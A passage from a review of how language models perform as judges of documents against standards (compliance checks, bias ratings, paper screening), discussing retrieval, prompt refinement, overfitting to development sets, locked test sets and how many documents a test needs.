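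Mariyanayagam attributes the two scores of zero to the guidance being too new for the models' training data. That is probably the main reason, but exact matching may understate what the models knew. If a model cited an article of the directive instead of a clause in the guidance, its answer counted as wrong.

The models also judged whether the measures recorded for each risk covered the control. A third of the records contained no measures, a third partial ones and a third complete ones. The thesis reports that retrieval raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 78.5% to 98.9%, but this relaxed count accepts "partially covered" where the right answer is "covered". GPT-5.1 with retrieval never answered "covered", and by a strict count it was right for 65.6% of records. A rule that outputs "not covered" when the measures field is empty and "partially covered" otherwise, without using the text, would score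 66.7% on the strict count and 100% on the relaxed one.

Retrieval clearly helped GPT-5.1 find the right control, but there is no good evidence that it helped either model judge coverage. Both models were cautious, whereas PACE apparently tended to call too many controls fully covered. The studies used different models, prompts and reference judgements, any of which could explain the difference.

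Developers could instead train a model on the standard. But specialised training seemed to help the medical models little on RoB 2, and an organisation can add a new edition to its search index much faster than developers can retrain a model.

### When a newer document has replaced the standard

Retrieval can also supply the wrong text. Garigliotti, Johansen and colleagues, in *Shall be machined*, tested models on 60 questions about an energy company's rulebook and found that they tend to follow statements in the prompt, even when those conflict with what they learned in training. This makes retrieval useful, but an outdated edition in the search index may lead to outdated judgements. A single word can also change a rule's meaning. The rulebook says that surfaces in contact with hydraulic oil "shall" be machined, so an answer that they "should" be machined turns a requirement into a recommendation.

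Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether models notice when an answer cites a technical standard that a newer one has replaced. They used standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes them as numbered documents called RFCs. The IETF's index records which RFC replaced which, so nobody had to label the data by hand. For example, in 2008 RFC 5321 replaced RFC 2821 as the specification of SMTP, the protocol for sending email.

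Shah and colleagues selected 48 replacements and wrote matched questions for each, asking which document specified something on a given date.

| Type of item | Example of the answer to check | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | RFC 2821 specifies SMTP, at a date after 2008 | Wrong, because RFC 5321 has replaced it |
| Control | RFC 5321 specifies SMTP, at the same date | Correct |
| Date control | RFC 2821 specifies SMTP, at a date before 2008 | Correct |
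| Decoy | RFC 6810, which a newer RFC updates but doesn't replace | Correct |

The matched items help identify models that simply object to old documents. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 faults, about as many as much stronger models did. But it also objected to 43 of the 48 date controls, where the old document was still in force. Without those controls, it would have seemed good at telling whether a standard is current.

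In the main test, the models saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. The test removed any sentence that mentioned the replacement, and a fault counted as caught only if the model gave the replacement as its reason. From the texts alone, GPT-5.5 caught 46 of the 48 faults, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43, Claude Opus 4.5 37 and the open-weight Gemma 4 26B 31. When the prompt also included a correct official record of the document's status, every model caught 47 or 48. Ordinary code that looked up the record would have caught all 48.

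The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". Real records often have gaps like this. The table shows how many of these 24 faults each model caught.

| Model | Texts only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record as an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
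| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four models caught fewer faults with the incomplete record than with no record, even though the texts were the same. They usually passed the answer without comment. The drop also happened with a record worded to state only that no replacement was recorded, which was true. Deleting a different random half of the replacements gave the same result.

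Trusting an official record is reasonable, and a correct one prevented false alarms. On the decoys, GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 of 48 answers when it had only the texts, and to none when it also had the record. Warning the models that the record was incomplete led three of them to catch most of the problems they had missed because of it, but the false alarms also returned. The models seem to have switched between trusting the record and trusting the texts, without weighing the two in each case.

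Shah and colleagues also added "the record and the evidence disagree" to the list of reasons a model could give. Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 faults, so its outputs did reflect the conflict when the format allowed it. The other three models rarely or never chose it.

The models also seem to have relied on how similar two documents looked. They objected only to decoys whose titles were nearly identical to the newer document's. When a replacement had a different title, Gemma caught 2 of 15 faults and Claude 7 of 15. Policies and laws may resemble their predecessors less than RFCs do, so models could do worse on them. Relying on a model's memory instead of giving it the texts also works poorly. In the pilot, Gemini saw only the citation, and it objected to all 24 outdated answers but gave the right reason for only 11.

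The safest way to check policies is probably to have code look up the current edition in the publisher's own list and put that edition in the prompt. A separate model check without that information could then look for replacements that the list omits, though with some false alarms. Shah and colleagues didn't test this combination.

### Two smaller tests

In *A Two-Stage LLM System for Automated Compliance Checking*, Ahola, Ginzboorg and colleagues report initial results on IEC 62443-4-2, a security standard for components of industrial control systems. A model writes an audit checklist for each requirement, and people check that it covers the essentials. GPT-5 mini then judges each item against the evidence, and code combines its answers into a verdict, much as in the tools that apply RoB 2's rules in code.

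When the researchers repeated the run, 99% of the labels were the same. The verdicts tended to be stricter than those of human auditors, and they were also stricter than the model's own verdicts when it was asked directly, without a checklist. One possible reason is that a requirement split into many items has more ways to fail. The test covered only two devices, both already certified, so it shows little about whether the system would catch a device that falls short. The poster gives no accuracy figure.

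In a master's thesis at the University of Washington, *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, Bhaladhare (2026) tested a tool that scores how well organisations manage the risks of their own AI systems. The test covered 30 controls for each of three invented organisations, giving 90 judgements on a scale from 0 to 5. Two human assessors gave the same score in 72.2% of these judgements, and the model matched their consensus in 81.1%.

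The model's higher figure doesn't show that it was more reliable than the assessors, because the two figures come from different tests. The assessors had to give exactly the same score, while the model only had to come within half a point of their average. If one assessor gave a 2 and the other a 3, they disagreed, but the model matched the average with either score. By the looser test, each assessor would match the average on 88 of the 90 controls, although this is partly circular because the average includes their own scores.

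The assessors also saw the expected range of scores before they started, which probably increased their agreement. The published totals are also hard to reconcile. For the best organisation, the thesis reports an average model score of 4.03 out of 5, or 81%, but an overall compliance score of 71%.

Some of the disagreements had more to do with the evidence than with the model. When an organisation described its adversarial testing but supplied no documents, the model gave it a 1 and both assessors gave it a 3. The model may have followed the written scale more closely than the assessors did. In three other cases, the software had sent Word files in a form that the model couldn't read. The model flagged the problem and gave low scores. After Bhaladhare corrected the error, a manual review raised the scores to 3 or 4.

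## Rewriting the prompt: what refinement gains and where it misleads

Prompt refinement means rewriting a model's instructions in rounds, after looking at its errors. Few teams keep the first prompt they write. Lai, Lin and Liu rewrote theirs until the model's ratings of three clinical trials matched the published ones, and OpRaise tried 27 versions per model before marking its essays. Refinement can raise accuracy a good deal, especially when a new draft adds information about the standard that the old one left out. But some of the measured gain may not carry over to new documents, and a team can't tell how much if it measures progress on the same documents it uses to revise the prompt.

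### Draft, run, compare, edit, repeat

Someone drafts a prompt, runs the model on a few dozen documents that experts have judged, and reads the cases where the model and the experts disagree. They edit the wording that seems to have caused the errors, run the model again, and repeat until agreement is good enough or stops rising.

Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, followed this procedure to sort about 1,300 papers on tests for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. They wanted to know whether any of the tests would help a government body choose a system. Two of the researchers labelled each of 54 papers, and the group revised its definitions over three rounds. Their first prompt was the exact instructions they had written for themselves as annotators, a sensible start because the model and the experts then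 worked from the same text. They then added and changed rules until the model agreed well enough with the experts and gave each label to about the same share of papers as the experts did.

| Criterion | Alpha between experts | Alpha between model and experts | Experts: papers that meet it | Model: papers that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks form a connected process | 0.63 | 0.29 | 8.8% | 27.3% |
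| Tasks are realistic | 0.73 | 0.58 | 46.9% | 63.6% |
| Tasks come from the public sector | 0.73 | 0.79 | 23.5% | 15.2% |
| Paper reports cost | 0.64 | 1.00 | 8.1% | 6.1% |
| Paper reports fairness | 0.48 | 0.79 | 8.8% | 9.1% |

Refinement failed on the first criterion, where the model accepted three times as many papers as the experts did. On the last three criteria, the model agreed with the experts better than they agreed with each other. One likely reason is that the researchers kept only labels on which both annotators agreed, which leaves out the hard cases. The model's percentages all fit a total of 33 papers, so its perfect score on cost seems to rest on two papers that reported cost. The main text mentions no separate papers for testing the finished prompt.

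Rystrøm and colleagues found no test that met all their criteria. They argue that the model's errors can't have caused this, because it was generally more generous than they were. That holds for the first two criteria, but the model was stricter on public-sector tasks and on cost, which were among the criteria that ruled out the most papers.

### Fifty-eight ways to ask for the same score

Editing a prompt can also change the results without adding any information. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), the largest test of this, used 2,780 health and life science articles from the UK's 2021 national assessment of research, which rates work from one to four stars. One person had scored all the articles by the official criteria of originality, significance and rigour. For each article, Gemma 3 27B received the official reviewer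 guidance, the title and the abstract, and had to output only a score.

The researchers wrote 58 short prompts that differed in small ways, such as using "grade" or "rate" instead of "score", and ran each one ten times on every article, for a total of about 1.6 million requests. (The paper's figure of 1.7 million comes from swapped digits in the number of articles.) For each prompt, they averaged each article's ten scores and measured the rank correlation between these averages and the human scores. The table shows some of the wordings, each tried with three or four synonyms for "score".

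| Wording | Correlation, ten runs of one prompt | Correlation, ten runs spread over the synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the title and abstract, lists the four scores | 0.229 | 0.279 |
| "from" one "to" four stars | 0.232 | 0.266 |
| The same without "from" | 0.330 | 0.367 |
| Lists the four scores | 0.348 | 0.373 |
| Lists the four scores and allows half stars | 0.355 | 0.368 |
| Lists the four scores "or a value between" | 0.377 | 0.387 |

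Including the word "from" in the prompt lowered the correlation by 0.1, which would have been hard to predict. Telling Gemma that it was seeing only a title and abstract, which was true, lowered it by slightly more. Allowing scores between whole numbers raised it by about 0.03. Spreading the ten runs over different synonyms raised it by 0.026 on average across 15 sets of wordings, and in 11 of them it beat the best single prompt in the set. This gain is modest, but it requires no reference judgements.

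Averaging helps because Gemma's scores hardly varied between articles. In one typical run with whole numbers, it gave three stars to 95% of the articles. It never gave one star in the whole experiment, although the human scorer gave one star to about 1% of the articles. Suppose one article gets three stars four times and four stars once, and another gets three stars three times and two stars twice. A single run would usually give both three stars, but their averages, 3.2 and 2.6, put them in order. Those averages are still poor marks if the articles deserved four stars and one. As with the essays, averaging corrects none of the central tendency bias, so it is more useful to a funder who wants a ranking than to one who has to award stars.

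When the prompt allowed fractional scores, a second run also changed the scores of 29% of articles, compared with 3% for whole numbers. The fractional prompt still ranked the articles better, because a score that can move from 2.7 to 3.2 carries more information than one that is nearly always 3.

Comparing prompts by correlation alone can mislead. One version of the simplest prompt, which didn't mention the scale, had the highest correlation of any prompt, 0.471, but it produced a usable score for only 161 of the 2,780 articles. For the rest, Gemma began writing a review and reached its length limit.

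### How much comes from the prompt and how much from the model

The researchers then gave the same prompts to five other models, once each. The prompts that worked best for Gemma tended to work worst for GPT-4.1 mini (correlation −0.68). Mentioning the title and abstract made Gemma's results worse but improved GPT-4.1 mini's.

| Model | Worst of 58 prompts | Best of 58 prompts | Mean of the 58 prompts | Average of all 58 scores |
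|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Magistral Small | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.29 |

The model usually mattered more than the prompt. GPT did about as well with its worst prompt as Qwen did with its best. Llama was the exception, because the gap between its best and worst prompts (0.38) was larger than the gap between the best and worst models' means (0.32). Someone who tried only one bad prompt with Llama would have concluded that it couldn't do the task.

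Averaging all 58 scores beat the best single prompt for every model, sometimes by a lot. However, the last column compares 58 runs with one, and averaging 58 runs of a single prompt would probably have produced some of the same gain. The researchers didn't try that on these models. The Gemma comparison is fairer because both sides had ten runs, and there the gain was about 0.03.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In one task, the models rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and another 500 for toxicity, with three lengths of prompt and four rating scales. In the other task, they judged whether answers to 600 difficult exam questions were right, with the correct answer in the prompt. The table shows how much the results varied when only one design choice changed.

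| What changed | Sentiment, points on a 1–7 scale | Toxicity, points on a 1–7 scale | Verdicts that flipped, all 600 answers | Verdicts that flipped, 47 ambiguous answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | 0.06 | 0.19 | not tested | not tested |
| Length of prompt | 0.05 | 0.15 | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| Model | 0.08 | 0.15 | 4.1% | 36.5% |
| Amount of reasoning before answering | not tested | not tested | 2.0% | 13.5% |

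Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that the model is the main source of variation in both tasks. That holds for the verdicts, where changing the model flipped about twice as many ambiguous cases as changing the prompt. For the toxicity ratings, though, the model mattered no more than the prompt, and the scale mattered more. A scale from −3 to 3 inflated the ratings, probably because zero looks neutral, when on this scale it means halfway to very toxic. Longer prompts that described each point on the scale reduced the inflation.

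Changing the amount of reasoning had no systematic effect, but it flipped 13.5% of the ambiguous verdicts, and changing the prompt flipped 17.5%. Ordinary variation between runs could account for much of both figures.

Prompt length hardly changed how many errors the models made, but it changed which errors they made. Wrong answers that the model accepted made up 81% of the errors with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest. At about 21 errors per 600 answers, the short prompt would accept 17 wrong answers and reject 4 right ones, while the long prompt would accept 11 wrong answers and reject 10 right ones. An auditor looking for failures would prefer the long prompt, though the two are about equally accurate.

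The average accuracy of 96.5% is flattering because the researchers took the majority verdict as correct wherever at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning agreed. This rule settled 553 of the 600 answers, so the average could not have fallen below about 90%, even if those verdicts were wrong.

No model was best throughout. For toxicity, GLM-5.3 came first in four of the twelve combinations of scale and prompt and ninth in two others. Averaging three models' ratings reduced the typical deviation from the human ratings by more than a third, because some models tended to rate too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancelled. The essay-marking models erred in the same direction, so averaging them gained little.

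### Whether larger models are steadier

Karmakar and Chatterjee tested ten small models, with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters, on five public benchmarks. They ran each question under five versions of the prompt and used four of these to calculate the spread between each model's best and worst accuracy. The correlation between model size and this spread ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 across the benchmarks and was never statistically significant, so the results don't show that larger models are steadier across prompts.

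In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had a spread of 8 points, while Mistral 7B, nearly twice its size, had a spread of 50. With only ten models, however, there could still be a moderate relationship between size and spread in either direction. For the film reviews, the confidence interval around the correlation of 0.26 would run from about −0.4 to 0.8.

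The position of the instruction mattered most. When the instruction and the list of labels came before the single sentence to be labelled, and only the request for an answer came after it, accuracy fell by 6 to 47 percentage points in all ten cases Karmakar and Chatterjee examined. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy fell from 75% to 28% when sorting news items by topic. On longer reasoning questions, the same change made almost no difference. A policy or a trial report is much longer than a single sentence, so the effect on documents may be small, but these studies did not measure it.

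Sometimes a prompt scores badly because of a fault in the scoring program. On one benchmark, asking for step-by-step reasoning seemed to cut accuracy from 71–90% to 10–20%. The program was looking for the answer in the first character or the last line of the output. When Karmakar and Chatterjee changed only the program, most of the accuracy came back. A team that trusted the original scores would have rejected a good prompt.

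Much larger models do seem steadier when the prompt changes. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tests, the length of the prompt changed accuracy by an average of 0.4 points, though their way of setting the correct verdicts hides some of the variation. *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (Susnjak, 2026) summarises earlier studies as finding that larger models are often less sensitive to wording, but that even strong ones remain somewhat sensitive. For small models, size is a poor guide to this sensitivity, and users have to test the wording.

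### Definitions helped more than an example

A prompt can also work better because it contains more information. Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the privacy policies of ten popular apps, including TikTok and WhatsApp. They also tested passage labelling, using ten older policies that experts had already labelled. A simple prompt named only the task and the output format. A detailed prompt added definitions and rules, such as what the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) requires a company to disclose.

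| Task and measure | Gemini, simple | Gemini, detailed | GPT, simple | GPT, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosures under one GDPR article (F1) | 85% | 90% | 94% | 92% |
| Finer check under two GDPR articles (F1) | 79% | 90% | 60% | 89% |
| Data practices summed over all policies (F1) | 86% | 81% | 87% | 88% |
| Labelling passages on data collection and sharing (F1) | 79% | 78% | 70% | 74% |
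| Terms that conflict with California law (precision) | 77% | 62% | 53% | 52% |
| Contradictions within a policy (precision) | 17% | 25% | 9% | 26% |

The detailed prompt helped most on the finer GDPR check, which distinguishes disclosures that are always mandatory from those that depend on circumstances. Only the detailed prompt specified how the researchers separated the two. It also helped with finding contradictions. With the simple prompt, one output listed it as a contradiction that one sentence named WhatsApp's Irish company and another named its US company. On the other tasks, the extra detail changed little or made the results worse.

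Aryal and colleagues then added one worked example to the detailed prompt for contradictions. Precision fell from 25.0% to 23.1% for Gemini and from 26.3% to 23.3% for GPT, and they conclude that further work on a prompt may not bring predictable gains. That is fair, but precision doesn't show how many real contradictions a model found. GPT found 10 among 43 candidates with the example and 5 among 19 without it. The example may have doubled the number GPT found, while more than doubling the candidates to check, but with numbers this small the difference could also be chance.

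Different prompts also turned up different contradictions. The researchers confirmed 18 across the two models and the first two prompts, and 15 of these were each found by only one of the four model-prompt combinations. Anyone searching for problems would do better to run several prompts and pool the results than to look for the best prompt.

### Letting a program rewrite the prompt

GEPA is a program that improves a prompt by trial and error, and Susnjak describes how to use it for tasks such as screening papers for a systematic review. One model, usually small and cheap, screens the papers, and a scoring rule compares its decisions with the labels. A second, stronger model reads the failures and the scoring rule's feedback, then proposes new instructions. The program tests these and repeats the cycle until it has used up a fixed budget.

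Susnjak keeps the review's inclusion criteria, labels and output format fixed, and lets the program change only the wording around them, such as advice on borderline cases. This is a useful safeguard, because a program that could edit the criteria might raise its score by making them easier to apply. Susnjak also divides the labelled papers into three sets, one for learning, one for choosing between prompts and one for a final check, and saves the finished prompt with its settings and logs so that others can inspect it.

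The result then depends on the scoring rule. In screening, wrongly excluding a relevant paper is usually worse than letting an irrelevant one through, so the rule should penalise wrong exclusions more. For bias ratings, Susnjak suggests penalising a mix-up between neighbouring ratings less than one between "low" and "high". A careless choice of rule does harm, as with OpRaise's essays, where squared error probably favoured cautious marking.

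Li and colleagues (2025) applied the prompt optimiser GEPA to risk-of-bias ratings of clinical trials. Reviewers differ in how they apply the bias tools, which limits what any optimiser can achieve. An optimiser that learns from one set of ratings will learn those reviewers' habits, including their mistakes, and its score will rise as it does.

### The best of 27 prompts

Suppose a team tries 27 prompts on 153 documents and that all 27 are equally good, each giving the right judgement for 60% of all such documents. On any particular 153 documents, a prompt will do a little better or worse than that by luck. The standard error, the typical size of this luck, is

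√(0.60 × 0.40 / 153) ≈ 0.04, or 4 points.

The team picks the prompt with the highest score. The highest of 27 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average about 2 standard errors above the mean, so the chosen prompt will appear to be right about 68% of the time. On new documents it will be right 60% of the time, like the others, because the extra 8 points came entirely from picking the highest score.

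In practice the prompts' errors are correlated, which shrinks the effect. If an essay is so odd that every prompt gets it wrong, it lowers all 27 scores equally and gives none of them an advantage. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two prompts, the expected excess is about

c × standard error × √(1 − ρ),

where c is about 2 for 27 prompts. The table uses the same 153 documents and 60% accuracy.

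| Prompts tried | Errors independent | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.6 points | 3.3 points | 2.1 points |
| 27 | 7.9 points | 5.6 points | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 9.9 points | 7.0 points | 4.4 points |
| 1,000 | 12.8 points | 9.1 points | 5.7 points |

Prompts that reword the same instructions for the same model probably belong in the columns on the right. If some prompts are better than others, the top-scoring prompt's lead is partly real and partly luck, and the score alone doesn't show how much is luck. An optimiser that tries hundreds of prompts is more likely to get a high score by luck than a person who tries five.

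Editing in rounds does the same thing more slowly. An edit with no real value might still change the judgement on six borderline documents, each as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Such an edit raises the score about a third of the time. A team that keeps the edits that raise the score and discards the rest gains nearly one correct judgement per attempt on average, although the prompt is no better. The gains shrink as more of the borderline documents are judged correctly, but the score never goes down.

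An edit that seems reasonable can also fit the development documents too closely. Suppose two access policies in the development set have appendices that contain only blank templates, and the model keeps treating these as commitments. Adding "ignore appendices" to the prompt fixes both errors. But the next company puts its yearly access review in an appendix, and the model marks the review requirement "not met". This kind of overfitting may be one reason Lai, Lin and Liu's prompt did much worse on new trials than on the three they developed it on.

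### When the experts move towards the model

Refinement can also change the reference judgements. Matalonga, Amalfitano and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Discovery*, report that this happened during their review of how the civil aviation industry tests software that adapts to its surroundings. Their search had returned 8,482 PDF files, nearly all irrelevant, so they built a tool on a small version of Llama 3 to filter them. Three of the researchers voted "yes", "no" or "doubt" on 58 files, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.49, and the team judged each new version of the prompt against the combined votes.

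Over several rounds, the share of files rejected by the researchers that the tool also rejected rose to 79% and then stopped rising. The researchers reviewed the files and noticed that the model had given the same answer for some of them under every version of the prompt. They also realised that working with the model was changing how they understood the criteria. They chose nine files, some because the model had been consistent on them and some at random, and the same three people voted again. They then revised the reference judgements for the 58 files and measured the final versions of the tool against them. One existing version got a different score although only the reference judgements had changed.

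To limit the model's influence on the voters, Matalonga and colleagues didn't tell them how it had answered and mixed in files chosen at random. They also list the feedback loop as a threat to their results. But the voters had spent months reading the model's answers and explanations, so hiding its votes on nine files could not undo that influence.

The new reading may have been the better one, since people often discover what a criterion means by applying it. But agreement rises whether the experts have learned something or have only got used to the model's answers. Which documents a team re-examines can also bias the result. If a model and an expert agree on 80 of 100 documents, and the expert re-reads only the other 20 and changes five judgements to match the model's, agreement rises to 85. The model and the expert may both have misjudged some of the 80, but nobody checks those again.

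The criteria changed as well. The first prompt had five rules for accepting a file and four for rejecting one. The last had 13 rules, including new ones against files on formal verification and on general testing equipment, neither of which appears in the published list of exclusion criteria. Some of the edits were sound. The researchers report a clear improvement when they replaced instructions to reject operating manuals with a rule that the file "is not" one. But the final prompt asked for "yes" if a file satisfied all 13 rules and "no" if it did not satisfy any of them, which, read literally, gives no answer for a file that satisfies only twelve.

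Refining the prompt could also raise the score without improving the screening, because a tool that rejected every file would score 100% on the researchers' chosen measure. The version with the highest score agreed with the researchers on none of the files they had marked "yes" or "doubt", and would have wrongly discarded one relevant file out of the 58. The tool scored 96% on a further sample of 368 files, but a high score was easy to reach because the researchers had rejected 89% of files in an earlier manual screening. The sample wasn't entirely new either, because the team had already run earlier versions of the prompt on it.

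The finished prompt produced considerably different results on three closely related versions of Llama 3. A prompt refined for one model needs to be refined and tested again when the model changes.

### Locking the test set

Testing the finished prompt on documents that played no part in the editing solves both problems. The team randomly divides its documents into a development set and a test set before anyone writes the first prompt. It uses the development set as often as it likes and runs the finished prompt once on the test set. The luck that helped the winning prompt on the development set doesn't inflate its test score, because the prompt wasn't chosen for doing well on the test documents. Rose and colleagues kept their development and test trials separate in this way.

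The lock on the test documents has to cover the experts too. They should judge these documents before they see any output from the model, and ideally at least one of them should have taken no part in the refinement. If the team comes to read a criterion differently during refinement, it should write the new reading into the standard, so that people and model work from the same text. The experts should then judge all the test documents again under the new wording, even those where nobody expects a change.

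A disappointing test result tempts a team to read the errors, edit the prompt and run it again on the same documents. This turns the test set into a second development set, and the next figure will be too high for the same reasons as before. The team can keep editing, but it needs new documents for the next test. These are expensive because experts have to judge them, and the team may not use them to improve the prompt. The number needed depends on how precise the figure has to be, but even a small locked set avoids the 8 points of luck in the example, which careful prompt writing would not remove.

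## From a convincing demonstration to a measured accuracy

A locked test set helps only a team that has decided to measure accuracy. Many claims about language models rest instead on a demonstration, in which someone shows or describes a few outputs as evidence that a method works but doesn't measure an error rate.

### What a demonstration can establish

Two expert reviewers spending half an hour each per trial would need 100 hours between them to rate the risk of bias in 100 trials. It makes little sense to ask them before checking that the model can read the files and return ratings in the right format. A few worked examples are enough to check this in an afternoon, and they also show which kinds of error to look for in a proper test.

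Siebers and Frantz (2026) acknowledge doing this in *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*. They work on agent-based models, simulations in which many individual actors follow rules. Researchers who build these models can use a standard called RAT-RS to document what data they used and why, but few do because it takes a lot of effort. Siebers and Frantz gave four language models the same prompt and a single 2011 paper about shop staff, for which a completed human report already existed. The language models answered 44 questions, 39 from the standard and five new ones.

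They compared the answers by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two texts cover the same content.

| Answers compared | All questions | "What" questions | "Why" questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and model | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Two different models | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Eight runs of DeepSeek-V3 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

Answers about what data the researchers used varied less between runs than answers about why they chose it, a difference worth testing on a larger scale. Siebers and Frantz also suggest that large variation between runs may mean the source paper itself is vague, which a human reviewer would want to know.

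Siebers and Frantz state that they don't aim for a statistically general result, and that their score measures overlap in topic, not correctness. The distinction matters for one answer, where the human report gave the simulation's purpose as "prediction" and DeepSeek gave it as explanation and description. Siebers and Frantz agree with DeepSeek, and Siebers co-wrote the 2011 paper, so the human report's answer was probably wrong.

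Their practical advice goes further than their evidence, though. They recommend minimal review for the descriptive questions because the answers were consistent across runs, but a model can give the same wrong answer eight times. The human report was also published with the standard, so the models may have seen it in training.

### What the demonstration takes for granted

Suppose a vendor shows an auditor a model's judgements on three company policies, and all three look right. The auditor must make several assumptions to conclude that the model will handle other policies equally well.

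One assumption is that the three policies are typical. The vendor could have tried ten policies and picked three good results. Even a model that gets only 30% of policies right would produce at least three successes in ten attempts 62% of the time. The vendor needn't be dishonest, since people naturally show the examples that worked.

The auditor also has to assume that a judgement with a convincing explanation is correct. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which models gave fluent or confident answers that disagreed with experts. An explanation can quote a real sentence from the policy but omit another that contradicts it, and the auditor won't notice without reading the whole policy. The clinicians in Li's study saw such explanations and corrected fewer than half of the wrong bias ratings.

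The demonstration also lacks a baseline. If 85% of policies meet a criterion, a model that always outputs "met" will be right on all three randomly chosen policies 61% of the time. The similarity of 0.50 between human and model in the study of RAT-RS is likewise hard to interpret, because no second person completed the report and two people might have differed just as much.

Rare failures usually don't appear in a demonstration. If a model badly misreads one policy in 100, there is an 82% chance that a demonstration with 20 random policies will include no such case. A demonstration also normally uses one prompt and one model, although the results can depend heavily on both, as they did when researchers scored articles with 58 similar prompts.

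Small samples are better at refuting a claim than at supporting one. If a vendor claims 98% accuracy and the model makes three errors on 20 random documents, the claim is almost certainly false, because a model that accurate would make three or more errors in fewer than 1% of such samples.

### How many documents a test needs

Suppose the model makes no errors on 20 random documents. Its true error rate could still be well above zero. To find the largest rate that is reasonably compatible with this result, set the probability of 20 correct documents in a row to 5% and solve for the error rate p:

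(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A model that judges 20 documents without an error could still have an error rate of up to about 14%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. With five documents, the bound is 45%. Lowering it to 5% takes 59 documents without an error, and 1% takes 299.

Most models do make errors, and the aim is then to estimate how often. For an accuracy of about 85%, the number of independent judgements needed for a margin of error of 5 percentage points is

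n = 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 196

Halving the margin takes four times as many judgements.

A framework with 30 criteria seems to make this easy, since seven documents provide 210 judgements. But, as with the security policies that PACE checked, judgements on the same document aren't independent, because one badly written policy can cause many errors. If ρ is the correlation between whether two judgements on the same document are correct, and m is the number of judgements per document, the number needed has to be multiplied by the design effect:

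1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 30 criteria and a correlation of only 0.1, the test needs 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9 times as many judgements as it would if they were independent, or about 764 judgements from 26 documents. Adding criteria hardly helps, because at this correlation one document never gives more information than ten independent judgements, however long the checklist. If the correlation in the PACE test were also 0.1, its 1,007 judgements for each of two organisations would together be about as informative about a third organisation as 20 independent judgements.

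An auditor who mainly wants to find failures needs even more documents, because only failed criteria can be used to measure how many failures the model catches. The table assumes 30 criteria per document, 15% of them "not met", and a true rate of 85% in every row.

| What the test estimates | Margin | Documents, ρ = 0 | Documents, ρ = 0.1 | Documents, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | ±10 points | 2 | 7 | 16 |
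| Overall accuracy | ±5 points | 7 | 26 | 64 |
| Share of failures caught | ±10 points | 11 | 15 | 23 |
| Share of failures caught | ±5 points | 44 | 59 | 90 |

The smallest numbers are rough because the formula works poorly for very small samples. A team can estimate the correlation from its development documents.

A quick study can produce a usable accuracy figure. Schmidt, Hair and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Use of a Large Language Model for Data Extraction*, spent three days in December 2023 testing whether GPT-4 could extract facts such as the number of participants from research abstracts. They wrote their prompts using six abstracts and didn't look at the 30 test abstracts until the prompts were finished. GPT-4 got 78% of 250 items completely right. Assuming a correlation of 0.1 between items from the same abstract, the margin of error is about 7 points. That is wide, but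 small enough to rule out the 98% or 99% that they think users might expect of such a tool. When they repeated the test, the yes-or-no answers and numbers stayed the same, but only 69% of the text answers were identical.

### When the choice of model decides the conclusion

A high accuracy can still mislead when someone uses the judgements to answer a further question, such as whether banks or hospitals have better policies. Suppose that 100 of 200 bank policies and 100 of 200 hospital policies meet a criterion, so the true rates are equal. The model judges every bank policy correctly but wrongly accepts 20 hospital policies, because hospitals often write "regularly". It is right on 95% of the 400 policies, with a kappa of 0.90. Yet by its judgements, 60% of hospitals and 50% of banks comply, and this difference is statistically significant on a standard test (p = 0.04), meaning that chance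 alone would rarely produce it.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labels from language models lead to wrong conclusions in social science. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models, using at least five prompts per task with each model. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, and compared each conclusion with the one the human labels gave.

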